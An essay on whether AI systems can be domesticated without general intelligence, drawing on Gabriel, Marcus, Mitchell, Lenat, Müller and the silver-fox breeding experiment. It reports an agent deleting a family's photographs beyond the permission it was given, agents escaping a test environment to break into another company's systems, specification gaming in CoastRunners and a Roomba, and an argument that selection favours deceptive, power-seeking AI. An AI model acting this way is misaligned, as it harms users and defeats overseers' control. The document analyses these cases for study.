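# Domesticating AI without general intelligence when its training data is too large for people to review

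## What the question asks

To domesticate an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to make it behave reliably within human rules and for human purposes, whether or not it understands or endorses the reasons for them. Researchers disagree about how much intelligence a system needs before people can domesticate it, and in particular whether it needs general intelligence, meaning competence at or above the human level across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Developers also train current systems on a corpus, a body of text, images or other records, that is far too large for any group of people to review, so nobody can check it for everything a system might have learned.

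An accident from early 2026 illustrates the problem. In January Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, described as a general-purpose agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) able to read, change and create files on a user's computer. In February a venture capitalist, Nick Davidov, told it to organize his wife's desktop. By his account, which the Ukrainian news site dev.ua relayed, the program asked to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, he agreed, and it then deleted a folder of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* put the loss at more than 15,000 pictures. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quoted a screenshot in which the program attributed the loss to a deletion command its script had run on what it took to be a separate,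 empty folder. The command bypassed the computer's trash, and Davidov recovered the pictures only because Apple's support staff pointed him to an online backup. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the event as alleged, based on a single press report.

To do what Davidov meant, the program needed to know that "organize" covers moving and renaming, and that permission to delete temporary files does not extend to other files. It also needed some sense that pictures of children matter more than a stray spreadsheet, and that these pictures belonged to his wife, who had given no instruction. Finally, it needed facts about the computer, such as whether the folder was empty and whether anyone could undo the deletion. If the explanation in the screenshot is right, the program failed because it was wrong about what a folder contained, though a model's account of its own actions is weak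 evidence. A better understanding of what photographs mean to a family might have led the program to check before it ran an irreversible command, but a crude rule against permanent deletion would have saved the pictures without that understanding. In its own example of tidying a desktop with Cowork, Anthropic invites users to add rules about what to keep, archive or delete.

### What "respecting wishes" can mean

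Alignment is the match between what a system does and what the people it serves intend or value. That definition covers several standards, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six of them. Applied to the desktop, they would require quite different conduct.

| Standard | What the system does | On the desktop | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
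| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Clears away "clutter", photographs included | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the words | Sorts the files and keeps the photographs | People can intend harmful or ill-informed things |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Archives whatever nobody has opened for years | Behaviour is an unreliable guide, and people choose badly |
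| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Stops before a deletion that the user wrongly thinks reversible | Rational, informed people can still want harm |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Keeps the photographs even if the user orders them gone in a bad week | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Leaves the wife's files for her to decide about | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

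Literal obedience fails in practice as well as in fables. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent learned to collect points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

General intelligence enters the argument when a system must follow its user's intentions as well as their instructions. Gabriel suggests that grasping the intention behind an instruction may require "a complete model of human language and interaction", including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. If so, even a program for tidying desktops needs very broad training. But a system can also learn what its user means by asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a model that fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits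 for the user on consequential decisions. A system that asks can manage with less understanding, but it must still recognize which decisions are consequential. The desktop program asked about the Office files but apparently had no reason to ask about a folder it took to be empty.

Watching what people do cannot simply replace either. Any observed behaviour would be the best choice under many different sets of goals. Gabriel, following earlier work on machine learning, calls this problem degeneracy. For example, someone who has not opened a folder of photographs for five years may not care about it, or may be keeping it for her grandchildren. Observation is also least informative about rare situations such as emergencies, where mistakes may do the most harm.

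Only the first four of Gabriel's six standards concern wishes in the ordinary sense. The other two, interests and values, can override what a person wants, so a system that acted on them might refuse a clear order. Domestication is a more modest aim, close to what Gabriel calls a minimalist conception of alignment. It means tying the system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, without first settling which scheme is best. Even this aim involves more than one person. Gabriel's standards mostly describe one person directing one agent, but Davidov's desktop already involved a second person with a stake in the result.

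### General intelligence and narrow systems

A narrow system is one that its makers build and permit to do one bounded kind of task, however well it performs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the standard examples of a chess program that cannot find its way across town and a self-driving car that cannot make a legal chess move, even with a board in full view of its cameras. A script that sorts files into folders by date would also be narrow. Claude Cowork, by contrast, is a general-purpose agent, even though Davidov used it for a small job.

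Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Google DeepMind's definition, a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. DeepMind's definition concerns what a system can do, while ARC Prize's concerns how efficiently it learns, so a system could meet only one of them.

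Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale could settle whether a system has general intelligence. A score that combines results from every kind of cognitive task depends on how the tasks are listed and weighted, and another list with other weights would be about as reasonable and would give a very different number. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along many dimensions, and that AI is likely to show "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some places and blunders that few people would make in others. So neither one absurd mistake, such as erasing a family's photographs, nor a brilliant result on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

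A dispute in September 2026 concerned such a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the company had declared the AGI era based on that score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gave two scores, which differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long sessions, using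 features that OpenAI designed for it.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It still called the result meaningful progress towards generalization. With the more favourable harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games that ARC Prize had designed to be unfamiliar. That is hard to reconcile with the view that current models are narrow systems, but it does not show how they handle an open-ended job in which other people's belongings are at risk. In 2026, a claim that a leading model has or lacks general intelligence is unclear unless it comes with a definition.

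### How developers make a language model, and what people read

A language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly actions, by predicting what comes next. Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI makes its data public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a family of the institute's models.

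Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of the larger model's training and its evaluation. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given.

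Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, usually starting with examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as more next-token prediction, on pairs of prompts and good responses. For example, a pair might match a request to tidy up the desktop with a response that lists the files and asks before deleting any.

Developers next use ratings to train the model. In the classic method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a reward model on those choices. The reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and it can score far more answers than any team could read. Olmo 3's developers instead used direct preference optimization, a shortcut that trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

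In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, the attempts are scored, and the software adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The score can come from a reward model or, as *OLMo-Detect* explains, from a fixed rule that checks the answer. Rules work well for sums and computer code. A rule could also confirm that every file on a desktop had ended up in a folder, but not that the owner was satisfied with the result.

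People read very little of this material. In pretraining, they choose sources and design filters, and software does the sorting. In its July 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists automatic deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods and says that some of the data came from other models. The example stage is smaller but still large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. At one minute each, the examples alone would take a full-time reader about 17 years. A large team could read them all if it chose to, but some may never have had a human reader, since Olmo 3's examples include machine-written ones.

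Rating is the step that depends on people reading. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. These workers read mostly the model's output and see none of the training corpus. Software again does most of the reading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic automatically screened 15% of the reinforcement-learning transcripts for its assessment of Opus 5, while its experts read hundreds of transcripts from various sources.

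### Two separate questions

The desktop case raises the questions of what a system must be able to do to respect people's wishes, and how people could verify that it does. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A twenty-line script that moves files and has no delete command is easy to verify, because anyone who knows the programming language can read it, but it will never work out that Davidov's wife wants the wedding pictures kept together. A large language model may well work that out. But even if it tidied a thousand desktops without losing anything, an observer could not tell whether it checked reliably or had just not yet come across another folder that looked empty.

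Even if people could read the whole corpus, they would still have to establish what the model had learned from it. Gabriel also argues that human choices and beliefs can be mistaken, so no amount of data about them can determine by itself what a system ought to do.

There are four competing views on whether AI needs general intelligence to be domesticated. The first is that a machine must understand the world before it can reliably do what people mean. The second is that people can train AI much as they trained animals, to follow rules even if it cannot understand the reasons for them. The third is that people can get what they need from narrow systems, each confined to a bounded task. The fourth is that general intelligence makes control harder, because a more capable system has more ways to get around the rules people set for it.

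## The view that a machine must first understand the world

People who give instructions leave most of what they mean unsaid and expect the listener to fill in the rest. Someone who agrees to clear a friend's desk knows without being told that the friend wants to keep the wedding ring among the papers. According to this view, a machine needs the same background knowledge before people can rely on it to do what they want. That knowledge is so broad that a machine with it would be close to generally intelligent.

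### Correlation and harm

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued for this view in the *New York Times*. Their article, *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis 2019), criticized deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which it described as the detection of statistical patterns. A network can learn to label pictures of Siamese cats and of the baseball player Derek Jeter. But it cannot realize that a picture of two Siamese cats is ordinary while a picture of two Derek Jeters is fake, because it does not know that there are many such cats and only one Jeter. Marcus and Davis also typed "Did George Washington own a computer?" into Google. The answer follows from two dates, but none of the first ten results gave it. In their view, machines lacked a built-in grasp of time, space and causality, on which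 much of common sense depends.

From this they concluded, "If all you can calculate is statistical correlation, you can't conceptualize harm." Their essay does not explain why, but one reason is that judging harm requires reasoning about causes. Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so a system needs some idea of what would have happened instead. Paramedics and attackers are both often found near injured people, and a system that had learned only which things occur together could not tell which of them had caused the injuries. Marcus told Violante, in *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, that machines must understand harm to weigh the risks and benefits of their actions. He gave the example of a driverless car that meets a unicycle on a city street and has to work out what the unicycle is for.

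Marcus and Davis concluded that society must either keep the current approach and greatly restrict what machines may do, or try to build machines whose understanding is rich enough that nobody needs to fear them. They argued that a machine that understood time, space and causality could be programmed to follow a general instruction such as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction.

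That last step needs more support than they gave it, because a poisoner can understand harm very well and still cause it. If the argument about correlation succeeds, a machine needs a concept of harm to avoid it reliably, but developers would still have to make that concept govern what the machine does.

### Doing what people mean

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reached a similar position by considering ambiguous instructions. In her 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalled learning to program on a machine with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When a command produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often. Mitchell treats DWIM as a small-scale version of the alignment problem.

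In her other example, the training went wrong. A programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backwards.

Neither DWIM nor the Roomba needed much knowledge of the world. DWIM probably worked as well as it did because the machine had a limited set of commands and the user had often just mistyped one. The Roomba's owner could have closed the loophole by adding a penalty for rear collisions, without programming the robot to recognize furniture. But he had to notice the loophole first, which he could do because he knew what he wanted and could watch the robot.

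Mitchell's argument is stronger for wishes that nobody can repair in this way. People want AI systems to be truthful, for example, but also to withhold some truths to protect privacy, avoid an insult or keep someone safe. She thinks the list of such situations is endless. She therefore doubts that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals by observing them, will extend from simple skills to kindness or good behaviour. She argues that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones.

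The truthfulness example shows that a system must draw many fine distinctions where people would draw them. It does not quite show that the system's concepts must be humanlike, because a system might draw those distinctions with internal workings very unlike a person's. Mitchell had already treated the matter as unsettled in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022). The paper surveyed the arguments for and against the claim that such models understand language in any humanlike sense, and proposed a broader science of intelligence that could study distinct kinds of understanding.

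In her Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell also argued that human intelligence is bound up with people's goals, values, sense of self and culture. She was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. She thought it likely that a generally intelligent machine's goals would have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing, as people's do, and that nobody could easily insert them. If so, developers could not follow Marcus and Davis's plan to first build a machine that understands the world and then program it with Asimov's law. However, her evidence comes from human psychology and neuroscience, which may be a poor guide to machines built in a very different way.

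### The argument in steps

Researchers call a problem AI-complete if they think solving it would take general intelligence, so that a machine able to solve it could also solve the other hard problems of AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in mathematics, where a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all the others. Mathematicians can prove that relation, but most AI problems aren't formulated exactly enough for a proof, so calling one AI-complete is a conjecture. Some of these conjectures now look doubtful. Machine translation was once a standard example, and language models now translate well, though defenders of the term could reply that the models became more general in the process.

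Together, the two cases suggest that respecting wishes is itself AI-complete:

1. To respect a wish, a system must infer what the person meant.
2. That inference can draw on any part of what people know about the world.
3. A system that makes such inferences reliably must therefore have general knowledge of the world.
4. So reliable respect for people's wishes requires something close to general intelligence.

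The first premise holds for most requests in ordinary language, but it fails where a designer has fixed in advance what a request can mean. When someone enters 7 × 8 on a calculator, for example, there is nothing to infer.

Doug Lenat, who spent four decades building a system of common-sense rules, and Marcus illustrate the second premise in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They compare two sentences: "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", and the same sentence with "roof" in place of "head". Readers know that barns have roofs and no heads, so they understand that "its" refers to the horse in the first sentence and the barn in the second. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that might be needed to understand such sentences.

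But the premise is true only of wishes taken together. Any single wish depends on a few facts, and wishes that arise in the same line of work tend to depend on the same few. *Machine understanding* (2026) proposes that claims about understanding should specify both the system and what it is supposed to understand. By that standard, a program that tidies desktops needs to understand deletion, backups and people's attachment to photographs, but not unrelated subjects such as horses. The second premise therefore assumes an unrestricted domain.

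A narrow task can still have an unrestricted domain. Driving is a single task, but a car on a public street may encounter a unicycle, a funeral procession or a child in a costume, whereas a chess program encounters only chess positions. Nick Davidov's request to organize a desktop was also narrow, but the files on a family computer can concern any part of the family's life.

The third premise depends heavily on the word "reliably". Suppose tidying a desktop takes 100 separate judgments and a program gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will finish without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts. At 99.99% accuracy, it will do so in about 99%. Many of the errors that the first program makes and the second avoids probably come from unusual cases, where broad knowledge helps most. So the premise is weak for a user who can tolerate a few misplaced invoices and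 much stronger for one who lets the program delete files permanently. Lenat and Marcus likewise limit their own requirements to cases "where the cost of error is high". The harm an error does also depends on what the machine has permission to do, and people can change those permissions without teaching the machine anything.

The argument's final step is its weakest because it treats general knowledge as general intelligence. ARC Prize defines general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system could know nearly everything people have written down and still not qualify. General intelligence does not guarantee reliability either, since people have it and misunderstand one another every day. The argument does support the more limited conclusion that a system needs very broad knowledge of the world if it takes irreversible actions in an open-ended setting, on loosely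 worded instructions.

### Requirements for a trustworthy system

Lenat and Marcus argue that such a system would need more than knowledge. They list sixteen capabilities that any general AI should have if people are to trust it with high-stakes decisions. Most are kinds of reasoning, such as deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation, and weighing arguments for and against. Others concern language, speed and breadth of knowledge.

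Several of Lenat and Marcus's requirements bear directly on people's wishes. The system should have a theory of mind, meaning a working model of what another person knows and cares about, and use it to decide when to ask a clarifying question. It should revise its conclusions when new information arrives. It should have an accurate picture of what it does and does not know, so that it does not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported claims. It should also follow explicit ethical principles, such as not lying or causing harm, while recognizing that these can conflict, as when a doctor hurts a patient by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place. Lenat and Marcus do not expect everyone to agree on the principles, but they insist that everyone the system affects should be able to inspect them.

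Lenat and Marcus make exceptions for calculators and calendar apps, which lack almost all of the sixteen capabilities but are useful anyway, because people understand when and how far to trust them. They thus accept that machines can be trustworthy without general intelligence if they are simple tools. They support the longer list with examples of language models' mistakes, but do not show that a system lacking any one capability would be unsafe. They also want a system to trace every answer back to first principles and known sources, which they acknowledge is a higher standard than people usually apply to one another.

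Lenat's own system, Cyc, was an attempt to meet these requirements. Its staff wrote tens of millions of common-sense rules and assertions in a logical language, and someone checked each one by hand before entering it. Lenat and Marcus illustrate its reasoning by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can use the rules that people love their children, that a first step is an important achievement, that the achievements of loved ones make people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, but a user can read every step of it.

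Cyc is therefore a rare case of a broad AI system whose makers had read everything they put into it. The work took about 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus concede that even then, Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, and that it handled ordinary language much less well than a chatbot. Its makers also could not read everything that followed from the rules, because a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. But they could trace any particular conclusion to its sources, which nobody can do in the same way for a language model.

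Lenat and Marcus also noted that people rarely write down what everyone knows, which leaves a gap in the training data that would be hard to notice by reading it. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. When they asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly. They proposed combining Cyc with language models, so that Cyc could check a model's claims and supply it with unwritten common sense.

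### How a test of common sense fell

The sentences about the horse and the barn have the form of a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011. He hoped that a machine would need common sense to pass, because the two sentences are too similar to tell apart by which words tend to appear together. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar problems were scoring above 90%.

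This result counts against the prediction that machines would need hand-built concepts to handle such sentences, but it does not settle whether the models understood them. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell explains why high scores can mislead. A model may have seen the test items, or close copies, during training. It may also be right for the wrong reason. She cites a 2018 paper on a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler.

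Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws the opposite lesson from the models' success. Mitchell reports his argument that a network cannot become good at predicting text without learning about the world the text describes, including people's hopes and motivations. If he is right, Marcus and Davis's statement about correlation could be true and still not apply to language models, because training on correlations would have given the models knowledge of the world.

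### Marcus and Mitchell in 2025 and 2026

Gary Marcus said at a conference in December 2025 that developers cannot really align language models because the models lack world models, as Axios reported in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). By a world model he means a store of explicit knowledge about time, space, causality, people, objects and events that a program can look up and reason with. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he denied that a neural network's learned representations meet this standard, even when its designers call them a world model.

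Marcus applied the diagnosis to an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He told William Brangham of the PBS News Hour, in Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that developers cannot simply tell agents not to harm people or steal credentials and expect them to understand. But he also read out a record in which an agent described its attack as "arguably unauthorized". This fits poorly with his explanation, because the agent described correctly what it was doing and carried on. Marcus could answer that it was only producing words that fit the context, as he has said of other models. If so, a model's correct statements about right and wrong are little evidence that it understands them, and people have to judge it by its conduct.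 Marcus himself put much of the blame on OpenAI, which was not monitoring its agents effectively enough to act on the warning.

Marcus's remedies still follow the choice he and Davis set out in 2019. In *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) placed his hopes in new architectures that can obey instructions, but doubted that anyone would pay for them. After further incidents, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) called on companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall cars with defective brakes.

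He also believes the industry has quietly moved in his direction. In an interview covered by Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming, which he counts as a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. This infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory without any knowledge of the subject at hand. It falls short of what Lenat and Marcus wanted because it restricts the model more than it deepens its understanding.

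Mitchell's recent position is more tentative. In The Yale Review she argues from models' strange errors that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are "not like ours". In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a word problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the fruit were small. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. The tests she describes used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. She also warns more generally that success on one problem does not guarantee success on a similar one, and that warning does not depend on these results.

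Mitchell also told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that coping with novelty requires something like world models, and that language models do not yet have that capacity. She added that people's generality comes more from being embedded in a society than from their individual intelligence. This complicates the case for building understanding into a single machine. A new office assistant does not know everything that might matter to her employer, and much of her reliability may come from having colleagues to ask, customs to follow and people who will correct her.

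## The view that AI can be trained as animals were

People have long relied on helpers that understand far less than an office assistant does. A guide dog can lead its owner across a city without knowing what traffic laws are for. It also learns to refuse a command to step in front of a car, so within its one job it does what the owner wants even when that differs from what the owner said. On this view of domestication, AI systems can become reliable in much the same way, by learning the right habits through training while the people around them understand the reasons for those habits.

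### Müller's case for domestication

The philosopher Luise Müller made this argument in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She starts from the fact that an AI agent usually affects people other than its user. A robotic nurse, for example, might do its work for the hospital and still fail to respect a patient's autonomy. An agent therefore has to fit the values of the whole social practice it works in. Müller thinks political philosophy is poorly suited to working out how, because its theories assume that everyone involved is human.

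Those theories assume that people have equal moral standing, are vulnerable, and can act for moral reasons. Individuals differ in how vulnerable they are and in how far their moral abilities have developed, but Müller treats these as differences of degree. A child, for example, is on the way to becoming a full moral agent. In her view, AI agents differ from people in kind because they have no wellbeing that anyone could harm, no moral standing and no moral agency. She uses the term "deep agential diversity" for a society in which people work alongside agents so unlike themselves.

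One way to reduce this diversity would be to build machines that are moral agents too. Müller objects that this confuses moral agency with moral competence. Moral agency includes what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls normative self-governance, the capacity to ask whether one's grounds for acting are good reasons and to act accordingly. People who have it can also criticize the rules they live under and change them together. Moral competence, Müller's term, is less demanding. A morally competent agent adjusts its behaviour to the morally significant effects on others because of training, habit or pressure. A dog that has learned not to bite the postman is competent in this sense. It obeys the rule without seeing why biting him would be wrong, and it had no part in making the rule.

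The distinction leads to a dilemma for anyone who wants to build moral machines. Müller argues that if builders aim for full moral agency, their machines will always fall short. If they settle for competence, they may succeed, but they will have mistaken morality for the application of rules, and the machines will differ from people as deeply as before. She concludes that people should accept the difference and plan around it, as they did with animals. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, whereas modern courts deal with the owner instead.

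The second half of the dilemma is a weaker objection than Müller suggests. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the writers she criticizes, had already conceded that machines may never be moral agents as humans are, but wrote that engineers must still get them to act as if they were. Müller needs engineers to do much the same, since a domesticated machine also has to follow moral rules reliably. She goes further than they do in spelling out who makes the rules and who answers for the results.

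Müller argues that only people should decide what an AI agent may do, without seeking its agreement, and that only people bear the responsibility and legal liability when it causes damage. If some agents prove too costly on these terms, society can ban them, as it bans dangerous animals. Müller also opposes fully automating potentially harmful agents or any process that requires genuine moral decisions. Caution should increase with an agent's autonomy and its users' dependence on it, so a social robot for dementia patients calls for more caution than a factory machine.

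These limits are hard to apply to a case like Nick Davidov's. He presumably did not think he was handing over a moral decision when he asked Claude Cowork to organize a desktop, though the files belonged to his wife. Müller points out that deciding whether a situation raises a moral problem is already a value judgement. A dog also usually has one owner, whereas Anthropic trained Claude Cowork and Davidov gave it permission to act. Her principle prevents either of them from blaming the program, but it does not establish how they should divide the responsibility.

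Müller also assumed that AI agents can operate only in a limited domain, mostly within the practice people deploy them for. This assumption supports much of her comparison with animals. A trainer can expose a guide dog to most kinds of hazard it will meet at work, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose agent that may open any file on any computer.

Marcus and Davis would object that a machine cannot adjust its behaviour to its effects on others unless it has a concept of harm. A possible partial reply is that a guide dog has to notice cars and kerbs and respond to them correctly, but does not have to understand what a death means to a family. This works only if the agent can detect whatever matters, which Davidov's program apparently failed to do.

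### How breeders tamed the fox

Müller takes her definition of domestication from the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. It is a relationship lasting many generations, and benefiting both species, in which people take significant control of a plant's or animal's reproduction and care so that they can count on a supply of something they want. In domestication, as *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* explains, animals adapt to people through genetic change over generations and through experience in their own lifetimes. Müller's examples of dogs and postmen mostly concern adaptation through experience, but genetic change had made those dogs easy to train.

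A Soviet experiment isolated the effect of breeding. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in Novosibirsk in 1959 to find out whether selection for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, patchy coats and other features that many domestic animals share. His colleague Lyudmila Trut later took it over, and her paper *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) described the first forty years. Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The staff deliberately did not train the foxes, which spent most of their lives in cages and had only brief, measured contact with people.

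Experimenters tested each fox pup every month from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old. They offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to other pups instead. After the last test, they assigned it to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human company that the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for animals that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs.

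In the years before Trut wrote, the team usually let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, 70 to 80% of the population was elite.

Researchers disagree about how much the experiment achieved. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, wrote that it began with "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the animals' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. A photograph from 1922 shows a promoter of the fur trade holding one in his arms. Patchy coats and floppy ears had appeared on the island long before Belyaev's work. Lord and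 colleagues therefore doubt that selection for tameness produced these features, and they found too little evidence that the features and tameness occur together in individual foxes. They accept that the breeding changed the animals' behaviour, but think it did so within about ten generations because the friendly tendencies were already present.

Belyaev's work with river otters supports that explanation. Lord and colleagues report that he started with wild otters that were not used to people, that few of them bred in captivity, and that he gave up the project.

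### Selecting behaviour without reading its causes

Belyaev's team judged fox pups by behaviour, such as whether they bit, and did not need to know which genes it was favouring. Researchers linked a region of fox chromosome 15 to domestication in a paper that Dugatkin dates to 2018, 59 years after the breeding began, when the farm had already been producing tame foxes for decades. Developers can similarly shape a language model without having read its training data, using raters who see only two answers and pick the better one.

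The training corpus is less like a genome than like the long history of hunting, hiding and rearing young that gave foxes their inherited tendencies. Nobody observed that whole history, just as nobody can review the whole corpus. The closest thing to a genome is the model's internal numbers, which training produces and which developers can copy exactly but cannot read as instructions. Post-training resembles both dog training and breeding. Developers reward particular attempts, as a dog trainer does, but the result passes to every copy of the model, as an inherited trait passes to a litter.

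The fox experiment supports the claim that people can change behaviour greatly without understanding what causes it. It also suggests that the starting material matters. Pretraining on human writing gives trainers a very wide range of behaviour to select from, including patience, tact and respect for other people's property, which makes a language model a better candidate for domestication than a wild otter. But the same writing contains fraud, cruelty and flattery, and nobody has a full list of what else training could bring out.

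Selection also tends to produce the traits the selector scores and little more. Trut's team selected for friendliness towards people, but the tame pups still competed for a handler's attention by "snarling fiercely at one another". A model that raters have rewarded for being polite to its user might still be careless with the belongings of the user's wife.

Older tendencies can survive as well. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals on fur farms, reports that domestication usually changes how readily an animal does something, without removing the behaviour. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were as motivated as before to perch and to bathe in dust. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* similarly notes that dogs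 still bite occasionally after thousands of years of breeding, and that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives. The article is optimistic about AI but concludes that developers must do better than breeders and make systems that never resist being switched off. If post-training works as domestication does, it may make bad conduct rare in ordinary circumstances, which is often good enough for an animal keeper, but leave the capacity for it in place.

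### Breeders or natural selection

Breeding worked because people chose the parents. In the wild, selection has favoured animals that put their own survival first, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that it will also favour AI systems that do so. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must leave more successors than others, and the successors must inherit the difference. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks expects competition to reward deceptive and power-seeking systems because they will be the most effective.

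In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that spaniels meet Lewontin's conditions too. They point out that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and that the result depends on this. When nobody is choosing, selection favors the individuals best at surviving. Dog breeders mostly wanted docile animals, and they killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is much closer to dog breeding, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. A system that showed signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance would normally lose its chance of having successors.

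They use "domesticated" in a technical sense, for any population whose reproduction people control. Such a population need not be safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs that sometimes attack their owners, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection follows the selectors' wishes, so the outcome depends on what those wishes are.

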